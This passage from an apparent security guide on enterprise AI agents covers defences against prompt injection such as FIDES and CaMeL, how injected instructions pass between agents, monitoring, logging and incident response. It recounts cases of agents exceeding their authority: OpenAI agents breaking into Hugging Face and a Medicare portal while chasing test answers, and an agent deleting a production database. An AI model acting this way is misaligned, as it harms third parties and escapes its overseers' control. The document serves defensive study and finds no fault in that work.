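| Set-up | Office tasks done | Travel tasks done | Banking tasks done | Slack tasks done | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent, policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
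| FIDES, no policy checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The task figures come from runs without attacks. The attack counts exclude cases that the benchmark marked as successful but the researchers found were not.

The policy checks stopped the attacks for both kinds of agent, but FIDES completed more tasks with the checks on. Averaged over the four environments, the ordinary agent's completion rate fell from 84% to 42% when the checks were on, while FIDES completed 50%, still far below the original 84%. FIDES did better with a stronger model, completing 68% of travel tasks with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, instead of 41%. Some of the remaining failures were intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is designed to prevent.

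The zero in the last column depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company can't know which fields future attacks will use. If it marks the staff directory as trusted and an attacker finds a way to edit a job title there, FIDES will let the text through. Marking very little data as trusted is safer but blocks more work.

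FIDES also doesn't prevent indirect leaks. Suppose the agent answers suppliers within the hour when the budget has money left and otherwise waits until Monday. The replies contain nothing confidential, but a supplier who tracked their timing could learn something about the budget. Costa and colleagues chose not to block such leaks because that would prevent the agent from doing most useful work once it had read anything confidential.

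### When protected agents work together

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether several agents are safe together if CaMeL protects each one. They used a lead agent, a database agent and a notification agent. They asked the agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie, and planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside address as well.

The database agent and the lead agent followed their original plans, but the lead agent included the summary, with the planted instruction, in its written request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the applicants' data to both addresses. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted by passing from one agent to another. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, no hierarchy of two or more agents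 can rule this out if any tool returns untrusted data and the agents communicate in the ordinary way.

Their fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each hand-off into an instruction channel, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads, and a data channel, which that model can't read. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. This is similar to the form that the mailbox agent fills in, except that the data can be of any kind.

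In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Each figure covers five models, with 949 attacked tasks per model. The 12.9% comes almost entirely from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without protection, which Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute to the benchmark's fixed attacks rather than to immunity. The laundering experiment is therefore better evidence for multi-CaMeL than these averages. Multi-CaMeL lowered task success by another 3.2 points in the asset-management test, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

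The repair covers agents in a hierarchy, where each takes requests from a single parent, but not yet agents that communicate through a shared place such as the team chat. The interpreter can also fail to track some dependencies, for example when an untrusted condition determines whether the program sets a value. One of the paper's authors, Ilia Shumailov, also helped design CaMeL, so the finding that its protection doesn't extend to groups of agents identifies a limit of his earlier work.

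### What came after

Newer designs mostly try to recover the lost usefulness. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents Prudentia, a successor to FIDES that shows the model the labels and policies so it can look for a plan that complies from the start. For instance, the procurement agent might confirm the delivery date before it opens a rival's contract. On WASP, a test of agents that browse the web, no attack succeeded against Prudentia with any of the models. Prudentia never needed a person's approval there, and it completed more tasks than an ordinary agent. But WASP may suit this approach. In AgentDojo, approvals fell to zero only for tasks in which the agent can choose its steps without reading the data.

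*APPA* (2026) covers what happens after a policy blocks an action. Software outside the model works out which permitted steps would let the task continue, such as getting a particular approval. Any exception it grants applies to a single call, and it can't undo what the agent has already done in other systems. GAAP, another design in Zhou and Zhang's survey, records disclosures across tasks, which could help if a supplier asks for half of a confidential figure on Monday and the other half on Tuesday.

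*The LLMbda Calculus* reports near-perfect security for a system called Randori, with no loss of usefulness in its tests. It also reports that four independent systems, including CaMeL and FIDES, fail on much the same small group of cases, and suggests that these cases mark a general limit of information-flow control. In one of them, a document directs a payment. If a buyer tells the agent to read a supplier's letter and follow its instructions, she makes the letter part of her own instructions. Labelling the letter as external adds no information, because she already knew where it came from when she made the request.

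## What can monitoring detect when an agent's actions are authorised?

Limits on an agent's access will not stop all misuse, so the company also needs to detect what gets through. Security monitoring usually starts with copying logs from separate systems into one central store. Software then checks these logs for known attack patterns and for departures from each account's behavioural baseline, a record of what that account normally does.

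Suppose again that the procurement agent approves an $8,400 invoice from the paper supplier, twice the contract price. Rules probably won't catch this, because the agent uses its own credentials and a permitted tool, and stays below its $10,000 limit. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes baselines as the only way to see an attack that uses valid credentials and legitimate tools, but in its tests, detectors that relied on baselines alone raised far too many alerts.

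Companies have the same difficulty with dishonest employees, who also have legitimate access. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) explains that an analyst needs to know the person's role, the current task and the data involved to tell malicious behaviour from merely unusual behaviour, and that a detector trained on one company's staff rarely works at another. For an agent, a baseline of normal behaviour may not last even at the same company, because a new model or new instructions can change how the agent works overnight.

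### Conventional detectors and agents

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) tests how well existing tools detect an agent misusing its own permissions. Many agents keep their memory, instructions and settings in files. An agent may have good reason to update these files, but a hijacked agent can use the same permission to corrupt them. The researchers compared 55 attacks with 60 normal runs.

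| Detector | What it looks for | Attacks flagged | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Files that have changed | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Activity that matches written rules | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of requests to the operating system | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| CART, a trained decision tree | Unusual changes to files | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

STIDE detected every attack, but it also flagged nearly every normal run, so its alerts do almost nothing to distinguish the two. CART raised few false alarms, but it could assess only 23 of the 55 attacks. The false-alarm rates are rough because the 60 normal runs came from only 20 scenarios.

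In 21 attacks and 21 matching normal runs, the logs always identified the file and the agent that changed it, but this information was the same for an attack as for a legitimate update. Chen and colleagues suggest adding context that these detectors don't use, such as the agent's current task and whether anyone expected an update at that point.

### What to record about one action

For the $8,400 payment, a usable record would contain the following:

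| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Procurement agent, version 14 |
| Person represented | Buyer, staff number 218 |
| Task | Check the paper supplier's invoice and pay it if it agrees with the contract |
| Source of the instruction | The buyer's request at 09:13; outside text read since then: email 5512 |
| Tool | "Approve payment" in the finance system |
| Data touched | Invoice 7731, the paper supplier's account, $8,400 |
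| Authorization decision | Allowed by the rule for payments up to $10,000 |
| Result | Payment 9906, due on Friday |
| Shared identifier | T-3317 |

The first field is useful only if the agent has its own identity. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities.

The source of the instruction is the hardest field to fill in, because the model processes everything it reads together. The record can only list what the agent had read before it acted, but this gives an investigator a short list of texts to check.

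The company should record which rule allowed the payment so that it can later tell whether the agent broke a rule or the rule allowed too much. Here the rule allowed too much, because it limited the amount without comparing it with the contract. The software around the model should fill in all of these fields, since a misled model might fill them in wrongly.

### One identifier across five logs

An accountant finds the payment a week later and searches the central store for T-3317:

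| Time | Log | Entry | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Supplier mailbox | Agent read email 5512 from the paper supplier | T-3317 |
| 09:14:05 | Contract repository | Agent read the paper supplier's contract | T-3317 |
| 09:14:09 | Staff directory | Agent looked up who is responsible for stationery | T-3317 |
| 09:14:13 | Finance system | Agent approved a payment of $8,400 | T-3317 |
| 09:14:15 | Team chat | Agent wrote that the invoice agreed with the contract | T-3317 |

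No single entry looks unusual, but from all of them together the accountant can see that the agent opened the contract, which listed a price of $4,200, eight seconds before it approved twice that amount. The only outside text the agent had read was email 5512. She opens the email and finds, in small type, the claim that the buyer agreed to a new price by phone. She can ask the buyer whether that call took place and search for other tasks in which an agent read mail from the same sender.

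Without the identifier, she has an account name and a time. If twenty copies of the agent were handling invoices that minute, the mailbox log contains about twenty emails that could have led to this payment. The systems' clocks may also differ by a few seconds. An invoice number might connect the email to the payment, but the directory lookup doesn't include one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that fragmented logs make a wrong payment hard to explain when several agents contributed to it. The respondent to the 1Password survey whose company had almost no audit trails for non-human accounts also described a major outage that began when an agent used an expired credential. Help Net Security reports that finding the cause "took forever".

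To create this link, the program that runs the agent generates an identifier at the start of each task and sends it with every tool call. Each system copies the identifier into its own log. Trace Context, a web standard, defines how programs can pass on such an identifier. If the finance system is too old to accept the identifier, its entry, the most important of the five, won't appear in the accountant's search.

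### Common formats for agent records

The five logs are also easier to search if they use the same names for the same things. The open-source project OpenTelemetry develops common formats for the records that programs produce, including "semantic conventions", which are agreed field names and meanings. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for an agent's identifier, name and version, the model, the conversation and the data source. It has no fields for the person represented, the source of an instruction or the authorisation decision, so the company would have to add them.

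These conventions are still in development. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. The article appeared on the site of TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway that exports records in this format, so Wang has little reason to exaggerate how unfinished the format is.

Field names have also changed between versions. Greptime (2026), a software vendor, lists changes in five successive releases, one of which renamed the field for the model's provider. A search that uses only the old name would miss newer records, probably without an error message. A later release added conventions for MCP, including how to pass the shared identifier between an agent and an MCP server, but Wang cautions that not every MCP implementation follows them. A company can use the conventions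 now if it notes which version each system follows and tests its searches after every update.

### What the records leave out

The program typically resends the whole conversation each time it calls the model, so a log of everything the model reads and writes during the invoice task would contain the supplier's email about half a dozen times. The six agencies note that agent logs are large and often repetitive, which makes useful signals harder to find. The company can save most of the space by storing the email once and referring to it by number elsewhere.

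A complete log also collects prices, bank details and employees' messages that the company otherwise keeps in separate systems. OpenTelemetry leaves message content out by default and warns that it is likely to contain personal data. Wang recommends deciding who may read this content, and how long to keep it, before logging it. The record of the $8,400 payment identifies the email only by its number, which avoids most of the problem. But if someone deletes email 5512 before the accountant looks, the line about the phone call is lost, so the company might keep copies of emails that lead to payments and other serious actions.

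Logs miss some activity, such as a connection that a currency conversion tool opens by itself. The agencies warn that a compromised agent could use a tool this way to extract data unnoticed.

Agents that employees install without permission are also hard to find, because they can behave exactly like ordinary programs. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) paired an agent with a "behavioural twin", a program that ran the same script with the same pattern of connections but contacted a different remote service. A detector that looked only at behaviour had to flag both or neither. The study's own detector could tell them apart by checking whether the program connected to a known AI service. This check identifies an agent, but the company still has to find out whether anyone authorised it. The study also warns that people will stop trusting a detector within a day if it interrupts them whenever they build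 software.

Finally, the agent's own account of its reasons may be wrong. The procurement agent told the team chat that the invoice agreed with the contract, which anyone could disprove by opening the contract. Its recorded reasoning might contain the same mistake, and a hijacked agent may deliberately record misleading reasons. The six agencies recommend comparing agents' reports with system logs and flagging any difference between what an agent said it would do and what it did. An agent's explanation can still provide a useful lead, for instance by mentioning the supposed phone call.

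*TraceAegis* (2025) proposes a detector that uses tool calls recorded at a gateway, including their inputs, outputs and order, and doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning. Such a detector could flag a payment if the agent hadn't opened the contract first. But the agent followed the usual order when it paid the $8,400, so the detector would also have to compare the amounts.

### Why most alerts are false

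Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose the company's agents together take 200,000 actions a day, and 20 of these are harmful. The monitor detects 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. The share of alerts that are real is

d·h / (d·h + f·(n − h))

where n is the number of actions, h the number of harmful ones, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The monitor correctly flags about 20 actions (0.99 × 20 = 19.8) and wrongly flags about 1,000 (0.005 × 199,980 = 999.9). Fewer than 2% of its alerts are real.

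If each alert takes an analyst five minutes, reviewing a day's alerts takes 85 hours, the full working day of nearly eleven people. After fifty false alarms in a row, an analyst may well dismiss a real one. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, one fiftieth of its current level.

The company could instead raise alerts only for high-impact actions, such as payments and changes to bank details. Suppose there are 2,000 of these a day and they include 16 of the 20 harmful actions:

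| | All actions | High-impact actions only |
|---|---|---|
| Actions checked | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmful actions among them | 20 | 16 |
| Correct alerts | 19.8 | 15.8 |
| False alarms | 999.9 | 9.9 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1.9% | 61% |
| Harmful actions missed each day | 0.2 | 4.2 |

An analyst can now review the day's alerts in a little over two hours. In exchange, the company misses about four harmful actions a day instead of one every five days. A missed action might be an email that tells the paper supplier what its rival charges, if the company didn't class ordinary replies as high-impact. The false-alarm rate might also be higher for payments than for routine lookups, because more payments resemble fraud.

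Analysts can also combine weak signals instead of investigating each one. *Dynamic Reasoning* gives rare signals more weight and adds up the signals for each identity, including those from linked identities. This made alerts much more precise in its tests. For example, a supplier's email and a payment are both ordinary, but a payment above the contract price soon after such an email deserves attention.

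When the company can define exactly what counts as wrong, a fixed check is better than either approach. Ordinary software can compare every payment with the contract price, and could have held the $8,400 so that nobody needed to detect it later.

### What detection tests have found

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) tests a similar way of narrowing what a monitor examines. Rules select risky actions, and a second AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, then examines each one together with the agent's earlier actions. The researchers replayed 149 recorded runs of simulated office work, 81 of them unsafe.

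| What the second model examined | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs wrongly flagged | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 47,800 |
| Actions selected by tuned rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 14,600 |

Selecting actions cut the cost, measured in tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), by 69% and halved the false alarms, but it missed some unsafe runs. In two cases, the agent had clicked a button on a web page and the log recorded the button's number instead of its label, so the rules couldn't identify the button.

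These detection rates depend partly on refusals. The second model's safety protections sometimes made it refuse to examine a record, mostly when the record contained something harmful, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a detection. Without the refusals, the 72.8% could fall as low as 55.6%. In one case, the model refused because the agent's task was to take screenshots "silently", and it accepted the same record once the researchers removed that word. Treating a refusal as an alarm is a sensible precaution, but a refusal is little evidence of how well the model judges records.

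The false-alarm rate was also unstable, reaching 24.2% on a separate set of 74 runs. More than half of the test runs were unsafe, a far higher share than in an ordinary office. If one run in 1,000 were unsafe, only about 1% of alerts from the cheaper set-up would be correct, even at its lower false-alarm rate of 5.9%.

In two further simulations, the system caught all 20 attacks and raised no false alarms in 20 normal runs. However, the normal runs didn't include legitimate sensitive operations, which would be the hardest to distinguish from misuse at a company whose agent makes payments every day.

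Academics have published detection results, including Zhang and colleagues at Purdue University and Chen and colleagues, but the available results from live use come from the monitors' developers. OpenAI ran a monitor on its internal coding agents for five months, covering tens of millions of runs, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. It raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them caused by OpenAI's own security tests, and none at the highest level. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 runs, few enough for people to investigate.

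OpenAI says the monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately, and some they hadn't. This is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice, so the comparison can't show how many cases both missed. The monitor also examined runs after the agent had acted, which can leave time to cancel a scheduled payment but is too late to recall an email.

*ADR* (2026) describes a monitor for company agents that filters sessions in two stages before analysts see them. The analysts judged 34% of the resulting alerts to be real problems and 49% to be false alarms. The other 17% were correct but harmless, mostly because the company's own security testers had caused them. Many of the false alarms came from long, complicated sessions, such as those in which an agent analysed a large body of code.

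Analysts can manage a queue far more easily when about half the alerts are correct than when only 2% are. These percentages cover only the sessions that reached an analyst, so they don't measure how many attacks the filters missed. Most of the real problems were exposed credentials. *ADR* reports that many other kinds of attack were extremely rare in live use, so even months of good results may not show whether the monitor would catch a planted payment.

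## How does incident response change when an agent is involved?

The accountant knows that the procurement agent read email 5512 and then paid $8,400 on an invoice that should have been $4,200. She has yet to find out whether somebody attacked the company, whether the agent is still making the same mistake, or what else it changed that morning.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the new version of SP 800-61, NIST's guide to incident response. When NIST published the previous version in 2012, incidents were relatively rare and companies usually recovered within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. The new version makes incident response part of everyday risk management and advises companies to share lessons as soon as they identify them instead of waiting until the incident ends.

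The usual stages still apply to an agent, with some extra work in each.

| Stage | What a company usually does | What an agent adds |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Writes a plan, lists its systems, makes backups | A list of each agent's tokens, sub-agents and stored memory; a tested way to stop it |
| Detect | Looks for signs of an intruder | The cause may be a malfunction or a bad instruction |
| Contain | Disconnects machines and locks accounts | Tokens to withdraw from several systems; half-finished tasks |
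| Recover | Removes malware and restores systems | Memory to clean; valid-looking actions to reverse |
| Learn | Finds the root cause and fixes it | The behaviour may not happen again in a test |

### Attack, malfunction or bad instruction?

At least three explanations fit the $8,400 payment. Someone may have written the line about a phone call so that the company would overpay. The agent may have misread the contract, in which case the line made no difference. Or the buyer may have agreed to a higher price by phone and told the agent to pay whatever amount was on the invoice.

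Each explanation requires a different investigation. After an attack, investigators need to find every agent that read mail from the same sender. After a malfunction, they need to check other payments by the same version of the agent, regardless of supplier. After a bad instruction, they need to talk to the buyer and review the limit that allowed the payment.

NIST's definition of an incident doesn't require an attacker, since it includes violations of a company's security or acceptable use policies, but every example Nelson and colleagues give involves one. Agents can do serious damage without one. Callum Evans, of the IT consultancy SHI, mentions the AI safety researcher Summer Yue, who nearly lost her whole inbox after an OpenClaw agent "lost" her original instruction. The mail server would probably have recorded little more than a user deleting her own email.

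The company shouldn't wait until it has the right explanation before stopping the agent. Responders sometimes delay stopping a human intruder because they can learn more by watching, but Nelson and colleagues warn that this gives the intruder time to compromise other systems. A company can copy its own agent's memory and logs before stopping it, so acting quickly loses much less evidence.

### How many more calls can the agent make?

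The company should first stop the program that runs the agent, so that the model can't choose any more steps. It then has to stop the authorization server from issuing new tokens and revoke the existing ones. Both measures are needed because a sub-agent or a thief may still have a copy of a token after the program stops, and a running program can replace a revoked token if the server will issue another.

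Some systems accept a token until it expires, even if the company has revoked it elsewhere. An agent making two calls a second could make up to 600 more calls with a five-minute token, and 7,200 with a token that has 60 minutes left. If the procurement agent has started three sub-agents that work at the same speed, each with its own 60-minute token, the four of them can make up to 28,800 calls.

Revocation signals can shorten this delay. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets one system send signed messages about security events to subscribed systems. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines some of these events, such as a session ending or credentials changing. When the company cuts off the procurement agent, its identity provider can send one of these messages to the finance system, which can then refuse the agent's token before it expires. If the message takes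 ten seconds to arrive and take effect, the agent can make 20 more calls.

| What ends the agent's access | Longest delay | Further calls |
|---|---|---|
| A 60-minute token expires | 3,600 seconds | 7,200 |
| A five-minute token expires | 300 seconds | 600 |
| A revocation signal takes effect | 10 seconds, in this example | 20 |

The message works only if the finance system's software matches it to the right agent and ends that agent's access. CAEP grew out of the need to end people's login sessions, so a company should test whether its systems also apply the signals to agents' tokens.

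Some systems don't support these signals. If only the contract repository lacks support, the agent could still make 7,200 calls there while the other four systems reject its calls. The company could make the repository's tokens expire sooner, have the repository check each token with the authorization server, or block the agent at a gateway. If an old system accepts an API key, someone has to delete the key, because many keys have no expiry date. Systems may also store earlier access decisions. In the scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, the agent that sorts support tickets kept using cached permissions after an attacker had taken over one of its components.

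Finding all the tokens is easier if the company recorded every delegation when it happened. Otherwise responders have to search five systems for accounts and sessions that might belong to the agent. If an outside provider hosts the agent, the company should give the provider permission in advance to suspend it. Nelson and colleagues suggest authorising providers to contain some incidents automatically, which helps when the company's staff are asleep.

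Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause new mistakes. If it has approved a payment but hasn't yet marked the order as paid, a buyer may pay the invoice again. Responders need to use the finance system's records to sort the agent's open tasks into finished, untouched and uncertain, and have a person check the uncertain ones. They could let the agent complete its current step before stopping it if it seems to have malfunctioned harmlessly, but not if an attacker may control it.

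### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to an internal research model with reduced safeguards. An office agent is unlikely to behave this way, but the response to the break-in shows that two companies can struggle to recognise that they are investigating the same incident.

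| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| July 5 | | Finds that someone has gained administrator access to an internal service; takes it offline |
| July 7 | | Resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise part of its production systems | Doesn't notice the intrusion |
| July 16 | Discloses the intrusion without knowing which model the agents used | |
| July 17 | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
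| July 19 | | Traces a new alert to one of its own tests |
| July 20 | Confirms that it has already replaced two credentials OpenAI found | Connects the incidents and begins containment |

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion through its monitoring, which uses language models to sort alerts. It closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the matter to law enforcement. It had a log of more than 17,000 of the agents' actions, but when it disclosed the intrusion it didn't know which model had powered them. It considered a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, but the model was OpenAI's unreleased prototype.

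OpenAI, by contrast, could trace activity to its own agents but didn't know what they had done at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders found Hugging Face credentials among preserved files and contacted the company to have them replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the intrusion, and its records also contained the address of an OpenAI system. Within one company, a shared identifier such as T-3317 can connect the logs, but these two companies had to compare their findings.

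OpenAI could have acted much earlier. In late May, an internal team saw agents communicating with one another and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity test. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. Responders had only established where the activity came from, though that may have seemed a good enough explanation because such tests produce suspicious activity by design. On July 5, OpenAI took the compromised service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, but the leaders of the response still didn't realise how much the agents were communicating. The tests resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

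Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The title of IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) is blunter, and the criticism seems fair. Better security might have contained the agents, but OpenAI also had several chances to stop them after they got out.

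Responders did not finish containment on the first day. On July 20, they shut down six workloads that agents had created, disabled 311 software repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts. OpenAI reported that all workloads from the research model's family had been shut down by July 23, but it found another copy on July 29. A company that runs many versions of an agent could easily miss one too.

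OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, the same day that METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked the two research organisations to examine only July 7 to 13. Their analysis therefore helps little in judging the June alert or the containment, and OpenAI's own account is the main evidence for both.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, the staff notified should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. An agent that makes two calls a second could make 7,200 calls in that hour, as many as it could make before a 60-minute token expired. If an agent makes payments, a company would do better to pause it automatically and investigate afterwards. OpenAI says its current monitor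 would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its detection with hindsight, so the claim doesn't establish how well the monitor would catch something new.

Hugging Face also had reason to classify the incident as an intrusion, and OpenAI to classify it as a system cheating on a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agent's intent helps explain its behaviour, but Hugging Face still had to replace its credentials and rebuild its machines.

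### Cleaning memory and reversing actions

A procurement agent that keeps notes between tasks might have noted that the paper supplier now charges $8,400. If the company restarts the agent with the same memory, it may overpay the next invoice too, even after someone has deleted email 5512. The company could restore the agent's memory from before 09:14:02, when the agent read the email. This requires regular copies of the memory, and the agent would lose anything useful it has learned since. Deleting individual notes preserves more, but someone has to recognise which ones came from the email.

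Responders also have to check everywhere the agent could write. Other agents may have read its message in the team chat and saved the price in their own notes. Something similar happened at OpenAI on July 19, when agents using a different model found material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI had rebuilt the service two weeks earlier, but that didn't protect it from what agents left there afterward.

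Reversing the agent's actions requires a separate decision for each system. A company can restore its own database to yesterday's version, but it can't restore a supplier's records that way.

| What the agent did | How the company can respond | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Approved an $8,400 payment | Cancel it before Friday, or ask for $4,200 back | The supplier may refuse |
| Renewed a contract at the higher price | Ask the supplier to cancel the renewal | The renewal may be binding |
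| Sent a supplier its rival's price | Ask the supplier to delete the email | The supplier has already read it |
| Told the team chat that the invoice agreed with the contract | Post a correction | Buyers may have relied on the message |

The company should hold any later payments under the renewed contract before it tries to undo the renewal, so the mistake doesn't grow. It shouldn't give this job to the same agent until someone knows why the agent made the mistake.

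Deleting data can be easier to undo than leaking a price, but only if a copy of the data survives. Evans reports a claim by the founder of the software company PocketOS that Cursor, a programming tool running a Claude model, deleted his production database in seconds. A production database holds the live data a business works with, such as customers' current orders. At that speed, a person has almost no chance to intervene, and even an access token that expires after five minutes would last long enough for the deletion.

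A company therefore has to limit the possible damage in advance. It can keep backups under an account that the agent's credentials can't reach, since an agent that can delete both the database and its backups may leave nothing to restore. It can also make the database keep deleted records for, say, a week before erasing them, and require a different person to erase them sooner. Restoring from a backup still loses recent work. If the company backs up the database at midnight and an agent deletes it at 4 p.m., the company loses 16 hours of orders unless another system recorded them.

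### Investigating behaviour that may not repeat

An engineer might give the procurement agent the same invoice and email again, see it refuse to pay $8,400, and conclude that the problem has gone. But an agent can act differently each time. If it makes a mistake with probability p on each run, the chance of seeing the mistake at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the agent overpays in one run out of 50, a single test has a 2% chance of showing the error, and 50 tests have a 64% chance. The engineer would need 149 tests for a 95% chance. These figures assume that each test reproduces the original conditions, including the model version, instructions, memory and tool results, so the company needs to save all of these at the start of the investigation. The tests should use the recorded tool results, because each test on the live finance system could make another real payment.

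Small changes to a model's set-up can greatly change how it behaves. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would attack the systems around it. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model used the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. An investigator who tested only that set-up might therefore miss behaviour that is fairly common in another.

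Investigators may need AI to read the logs. Hugging Face tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. The analysis took hours, and Hugging Face says it would usually take days. It advises others to choose and test such a model before an incident. For a company with one procurement agent, ordinary log searches may be enough.

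### The Medicare portal

Reviews that began after the Hugging Face intrusion uncovered an earlier incident at Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance programme, Medicare. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending had gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal on June 18 (June 19 in Australia). According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records.

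Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports how long the response took, based on documents the government released in November. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12, 54 days after it happened. It waited another 29 days, until September 10, to email Services Australia's address for security tips from the public. The agency's security team read the email the next afternoon, confirmed the vulnerability on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. Only about five of the 88 days between the incident and the shutdown came after OpenAI's email.

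Services Australia apparently had no alert of its own. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on October 6 that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Once the agency knew, it searched its logs to check that the agent had done only what OpenAI described. A victim can use the operator's account to decide where to look, but it needs its own evidence because the operator may have missed something or have reason to understate the incident.

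Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He now thinks it is "better to inform even with partial information". That seems right, because a company can admit in its first message that the facts are uncertain and still let the victim fix the vulnerability. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI has promised to notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly. By the time of the hearing, it had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents.

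### Who must notify whom?

The procurement agent might get into a closed part of the paper supplier's website while looking for a discount. The company that runs the agent may learn of this from its logs before the supplier does. But breach laws often require whoever held the data to report the breach, and whether they apply depends largely on what data the intruder reached. The supplier may therefore have to report a breach it doesn't know about, and the company running the agent may have no legal duty to disclose it.

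Nelson and colleagues advise companies to notify affected third parties as laws, regulations and contracts require. This is little help when none of them covers the case. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to Australia's parliament that notification was at their own discretion. Both said they would welcome a legal duty to notify. The briefing for the responsible minister also described the Medicare incident as having no regulatory implications.

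In November 2026, the Australian government announced plans to require companies that develop the most advanced AI models to report such incidents to it rapidly, with a bill due in 2027. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, notes that the announcement gives no start date and no thresholds for which companies are covered. As announced, the duty probably wouldn't require the company with the procurement agent to tell its paper supplier anything.

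The announcement also doesn't say whether the government could use a company's report against it. Without some protection, a company might delay its report while lawyers decide what to admit, but too much protection could let a careless company avoid responsibility by reporting promptly.

A legal deadline doesn't guarantee a prompt report either. Auditors found that Services Australia took at least 50 days to report 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

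Companies can settle some of this by contract. The company and the paper supplier could agree to tell each other within a day if one's agent enters the other's systems without permission, and each name a contact and a backup. The first message should include the times, the accounts the agent used, what it read or changed, and whether it still has access. Nelson and colleagues recommend giving outsiders a way to report possible incidents and monitoring those reports carefully. Otherwise, a supplier that checks its security inbox once a day could leave an agent's access open for up to 24 hours after a warning arrives.

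## How do agents change supplier risk?

A company's procurement agent relies on businesses that the company's buyers never deal with. One runs the model, others wrote the tools, and some may hold access tokens for the company's systems. Companies usually assess such suppliers with a questionnaire before signing a contract and about once a year afterwards, and may ask for a certificate or report from an outside auditor. These checks can reveal that a supplier has no backups or no security staff, but they show its condition only at the time of the review, and an agent's suppliers can change a great deal between reviews.

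| Outside party | What it can reach | What it can change without notice | What a yearly review misses |
|---|---|---|---|
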